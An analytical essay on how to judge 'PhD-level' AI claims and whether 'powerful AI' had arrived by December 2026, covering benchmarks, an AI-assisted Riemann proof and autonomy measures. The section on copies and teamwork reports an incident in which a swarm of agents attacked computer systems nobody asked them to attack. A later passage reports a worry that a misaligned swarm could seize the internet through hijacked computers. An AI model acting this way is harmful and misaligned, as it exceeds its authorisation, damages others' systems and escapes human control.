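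Grok 4's scores show how much test conditions matter. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the model scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6% with them. Engadget reported more than 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses several agents. A headline could have used any of these numbers. The choice of exam matters too. Astra has the highest GPQA score in OpenAI's comparison, but it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0%.

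### Five questions to ask

A reader can check a "PhD-level" claim by asking these questions in order:

1. Which test is the claim based on?
2. Which people did the company compare the model with, and under what conditions?
3. Are the tasks exam questions or a researcher's actual work?
4. How often does the model fail easier versions of the tasks?
5. Who ran the test?

Some claims, such as "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", can't be checked because they name no test. Even when a claim names a test, the test may be poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed a batch of eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

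The conditions include time, tools and the number of attempts. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high school students, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, which is what students get. It scored 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers.

The third question matters because exam questions leave out much of what researchers do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch AI concluded that models were reliable on well-defined tasks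 but failed at the more open-ended parts of the work. Astra's 96% on GPQA would not have predicted this result, though 11 tasks from one organisation are a small sample.

The fourth question matters because AI systems have uneven ability. One system can beat experts on some tasks and fail easy ones. Examiners don't check for this in people, because someone who can solve graduate problems in quantum mechanics can almost certainly count. A tester can look for such failures by rewording a question, changing its numbers or asking a simpler one, and should report how often the model fails, since a few examples show only that failures are possible.

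It matters who ran the test, because developers choose the settings for their own models. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings. The standard error of Epoch AI's GPQA results is about 2 to 3 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of three or four points, but not one of ten.

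### The o1 claim from start to finish

OpenAI's claim about o1 passes the first question. The test was GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question, at the setting that used the most compute. But the model customers could use when OpenAI made the claim was o1-preview, which scored 73.3%.

The people were PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted. OpenAI's post does not mention how many there were, how long they had or whether they could use the web. The model led by about 15 questions. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about three percentage points for o1. The lead is therefore probably real but not large.

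o1's scores also varied widely by subject, from 92.8% in physics to 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not publish the experts' scores by subject, so the post doesn't show whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. That is doubtful, because o1's chemistry score is lower than the experts' overall average.

OpenAI's own warning made clear that the tasks were exam questions. Some independent evidence on easier tasks favoured o1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* tested it on simple puzzles that had tripped up earlier models, such as whether 9.9 is more than 9.11, and found it surprisingly hard to find puzzles that o1 got wrong. o1 still got a few wrong, but the puzzles were one person's collection and don't give a failure rate.

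Finally, OpenAI ran both the model's test and the human comparison. If an outside tester had found a gap as large as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 would have scored below the PhD holders. None of this makes OpenAI's sentence false. The results support the conclusion that o1 answered somewhat more of 198 multiple-choice science questions correctly than a group of PhD holders did. Its strength was mostly in physics, so the results don't support calling it a PhD-level chemist.

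### Hassabis's objection

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was "nonsense" to call current systems "PhD intelligences". He argued that they had some PhD-level skills but did not perform at that level in every area, and could still make simple mistakes in high school mathematics or counting. Hassabis was criticising his competitors' marketing, and his own definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with systems that had only some. But the claims he was criticising did go well beyond the evidence.

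The best reply is that a tool doesn't have to be consistent to be worth a PhD holder's help. Suppose a task takes a chemist a time *t*, checking the model's answer takes a time *c*, and the model is right with probability *p*. If the chemist catches every error and then does the task by hand, using the model saves time on average whenever

*p* × *t* > *c*.

If a task takes a chemist two hours to do and 15 minutes to check, the model is worth using even if it is right only one time in seven, and whether it can count matters little to the chemist.

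This reply works much better for specialists than for the general public, because it depends on being able to check answers easily and reliably. The outsiders who took GPQA got only 34% right, even with web access and half an hour per question, so they would have been poor judges of a model's answers. People consult an expert largely because they cannot check the advice themselves. An occasional confident mistake is a serious problem for them, and they are also the most likely to take "PhD-level expert in any topic" at face value.

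Part of the objection is now out of date, because counting mistakes are no longer a good argument against the best models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answered "almost". He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but wrote that the unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

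The point about performing across the board has held up better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six newer models on Epoch AI's work tasks, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. Models were also weak at learning from experience, at least in the summer, when *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) described a benchmark built on a complex board game in which they struggled to improve with practice. Meanwhile, Astra improved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, which is more than most doctoral theses in mathematics achieve, so "PhD-level" now overstates some of what these models do and understates the rest.

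### Why PhD level is not powerful AI

A model that matched PhD holders in every field would still fall short of Amodei's definition, which uses Nobel Prize winners as its standard. A doctorate is an entry qualification for research. Candidates usually spend several years on one problem with a supervisor's help, and the result has to be new and sound but not important. American universities alone award more than 50,000 research doctorates a year, and most people with doctorates never produce anything close to Nobel-winning work. GPQA sets a lower standard than a doctorate, because it tests knowledge and reasoning that students need for research but doesn't require them to do any.

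Such a model would have broader expertise than any person. A PhD chemist is not an expert in most of physics or biology, but the model would be a specialist in every field. It would meet the "most relevant fields" part of Amodei's definition but not the requirement to be smarter than a Nobel laureate.

Running millions of copies of a model that matches a typical PhD holder would not produce an exceptional scientist. People with doctorates vary enormously, and prizes go to a few exceptional ones, but copies of one model start out identical.

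## How to judge whether powerful AI has arrived

Evidence that powerful AI exists has to come from discoveries and finished work, because exam scores cannot show it. By December 2026 there was plenty of both kinds of evidence, but it was much stronger for some of Amodei's conditions than for others. It was strongest for mathematics, one of the fields in his intelligence condition.

### Mathematics

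On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In the version that Aaronson calls the easiest to understand (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), the number of primes up to *n* differs from the standard estimate by at most √*n* times a slowly growing factor. When *n* is a trillion, there are about 38 billion primes up to *n*, and √*n* is only a million.

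Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), after confirming that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept it. Understanding the proof will take longer. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein checked the code separately and began a guide for human readers. The 265-page draft he posted, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove.

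Alpöge's own contribution matters here because Amodei's condition is about what the AI can do. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had Claude and himself combining two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the corresponding situation in the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

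Alpöge gives one example for mathematicians. An older proof of a related result depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The toy setting suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a tool from another part of number theory. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain should have √*X* links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links. He expected this proposal to astonish his colleagues.

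Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of its human guide, Alpöge. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had set Claude the same problem, and it failed. Anthropic did not expect the techniques from that attempt to lead to a proof. Alpöge's guidance may not fully explain the difference, because other things had also changed by November. OpenAI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis, and Alpöge's own timeline of advances starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October.

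Many other results needed far less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. On 24 November, OpenAI released a partly machine-checked proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the exponent as a central question in its field for more than fifty years. The exponent measures how fast the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices, or square grids of numbers, grows as the grids get larger. If each side of the grids doubles, the method taught in school takes 8 times as many operations. Many researchers hoped for a method that would take barely more than 4 times as many.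 OpenAI's proof puts the figure at 2 to the power 9/4, or about 4.8.

Benchmark results support the same conclusion. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. This adds little to the evidence from the proofs, though, because the benchmark's problems have known answers. Any mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis without help would be a candidate for the field's highest prizes, so AI has reached Amodei's standard in mathematics.

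### Who chose the problems

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, objected to Amodei's vision in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). Wolf had been an excellent student but, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He concluded that answering questions set by others, as students do, takes different skills from asking questions nobody has thought of, as great scientists do, often against everything their contemporaries believe. Copernicus was one example. Because models learn from what people have already written, Wolf expected Amodei's datacenter to hold yes-men instead of geniuses.

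The 2026 results mostly fit his description of a good student, since Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis and human researchers posed the question about matrices. OpenAI's public collection of machine-written mathematics had grown to 730 manuscripts by late November. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave its model about 4,000 open research questions, according to the Chinese news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (凤凰网, 2026).

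But solving an old problem can require very new ideas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need new mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. A yes-man would not have got far with such a problem. So Wolf's objection looks wrong about originality within a proof, though it may still be right about choosing what to prove.

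Claude came closest to posing a new question in August, when it tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Sumner had not asked for this result, and his messages were mostly encouragement. However, mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so Claude had improved the answer to an existing question.

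Wolf's objection barely weakens Amodei's intelligence condition, which requires proofs of unsolved theorems regardless of who poses them. It is a bigger problem for the forecast about biology. Nobody had set biologists the problem of editing genes with CRISPR, and the hard part was noticing a problem worth solving. A laboratory could test for this skill by asking a model for research questions instead of answers, then counting how many of the questions specialists take up over the next few years. This test would be slow, but easier to run than Hassabis's test with general relativity.

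### Medicine, biology and novels

Outside mathematics, the best result is in medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

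These gaps are large, but the comparison is with generalists, who would normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist. The cases also had known diagnoses. A laureate in medicine usually wins the prize for discovering something about the body that no physician knew, and the study did not test for that.

The evidence from laboratory biology is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models were from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026. The trial also tested how well models coach beginners, which even an excellent biologist might do badly.

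AI is closer to Amodei's standard in programming. Amodei wrote in June that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies, but volume is a poor measure of skill. The Riemann proof is better evidence, since a library of 17 million lines that compiles without errors is surely a difficult codebase. Williams thinks the library is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have written.

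Novels are different because no software can check them. Critics could compare AI novels with those of prize-winning authors without knowing which were which, but they would disagree, as prize juries do. Of the five fields Amodei names, mathematics and arguably programming meet the standard. The evidence for biology, engineering and writing is too thin, so AI hasn't been shown to meet the standard in "most" of the five.

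### Working alone

Williams suggests that AI could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) addresses this possibility more directly than any mathematics test. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, such as architecture, game development and video animation, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. The best agent did this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

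Progress has been very fast, but the best model still fails on nearly three in five projects. These results compare AI with the professional a client happened to hire, whereas Amodei's interface condition requires AI to beat the most capable people in the world at every remote task. AI is therefore a long way from meeting that condition.

METR measures autonomy by how long a task takes a person. The figure that Amodei cited in January was about four hours, at 50% reliability, for Claude Opus 4.5. To see how far that is from a week of dependable work, suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

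2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with an *h* of four hours completes a 40-hour task about once in a thousand attempts. It needs an *h* of about 263 hours, six doublings from four, to complete the task nine times in ten. METR had found a doubling time of roughly four months for 2024 and 2025, and at that pace six doublings take two years. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If the doubling time has also halved, six doublings take one year.

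Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so models might reach that level at any time between now and late 2027. This extrapolation rests on a crude assumption. Agents can notice and repair their mistakes, which would help them on long tasks, but METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In the August attempt, a model worked for more than a day with almost no help, though it stopped after its first 650 ideas and resumed because somebody told it to.

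### Copies, speed and teamwork

The number of copies depends on electricity and chips. An AI chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so a one-gigawatt datacenter can run roughly half a million to a million chips. If each copy of a model needed a whole chip, the datacenter could hold up to a million copies. In practice many copies share the same chips, so "millions" is plausible for the largest sites. In February Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. The number of copies per site remains uncertain because companies rarely publish how many can share a chip when each is working on a demanding task.

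The August attempt gives some idea of speed. Claude produced 31 million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 23 million words, in two sessions, the second of which lasted a day and a half. Someone typing 40 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than four and a half years to write that much. The comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because mathematicians don't spend their days typing and most of those words didn't lead to a result.

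The 60 copies also refereed one another's work, which is real collaboration. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a more troubling example, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents worked together effectively, but hardly "in the same way humans would".

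### A verdict on each condition

| Condition | Evidence in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Laureate standard in mathematics and arguably programming; little to go on in biology, engineering and writing | Partly met |
| Interfaces | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, against ordinary professionals | Not met |
| Autonomy | More than a day of research with little help; reliability over a week unproven | Partly met |
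| Equipment | The condition sets no level of skill | Untestable as worded |
| Copies and speed | Enough chips and power for about a million copies per gigawatt or more; fast reading and writing | Probably met |
| Organisation | Separate copies work easily; teams of agents get results but can go badly wrong | Partly met |

Powerful AI had therefore not arrived. A more lenient reading of the interface condition wouldn't change this conclusion, because the best model usually failed to match the freelancer, let alone the world's best.

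### Amodei's forecasts

| Date | Forecast | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Could be one to two years away, or considerably further | Early 2027 to early 2028, or later |
| February 2026, interview with Patel | About even odds of one to two years, "maybe more like one to three"; 90% within ten years | Even odds by early 2028 or 2029 |
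| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two longer | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

None of these forecasts has failed yet. The earliest plausible date has slipped from 2026 to 2027, but Amodei's 2024 essay gave 2026 only as a possibility. In February he recalled his forecast as "2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he had written. Anthropic committed to a date in 2025, predicting that its weaker version of powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, so that forecast will be the first to reach its date.

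In the more urgent September essay, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This forecast is about one dangerous ability, which a system could have without meeting the other conditions for powerful AI.

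Patel doubted that Amodei was acting on his own forecast, and asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was a year or two off. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but unsure how quickly revenue would follow, and that a company that bought a trillion dollars of computing power a year too early would go bankrupt. This answer is sensible, but it means outsiders can infer little about Amodei's beliefs from Anthropic's spending.

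People who expected slower progress have also predicted poorly, at least in mathematics. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that any more of these problems would be solved by the end of 2026.

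### "We would know it"

In the same February interview, Patel suggested that some people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models are not good enough. Amodei replied that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it". He said everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know, though people in rural areas might not. He thought it was very clear that the country did not exist yet.

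He was surely right about February, but his remark is a poor general test because it relies on visible effects. He argued in his 2024 essay that experiments, regulation and habit delay those effects. Later in the interview, he said that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the country of geniuses, or conceivably five, so someone who watched only the economy could miss the arrival of powerful AI for that long.

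The test works better in fields where a good idea can quickly become a finished result. New medicines take years to reach patients, so a lack of cures in December 2026 is almost no evidence either way. Proofs don't need clinical trials, and mathematics did change visibly within six months. Freelance computer work also has few physical delays. If millions of geniuses were available to do it, the score on the Remote Labor Index ought to be close to 100%. The actual score of 41.3% is better evidence that they were not available than any growth or health statistic.

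That score comes from a publicly sold model, but companies keep stronger ones for their own use. An unreleased model wrote most of OpenAI's manuscripts, and another produced Claude's result in August. A country of geniuses could begin inside one company, and the US government would know only if the company told it. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, which should help. But when METR published its November assessment, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.
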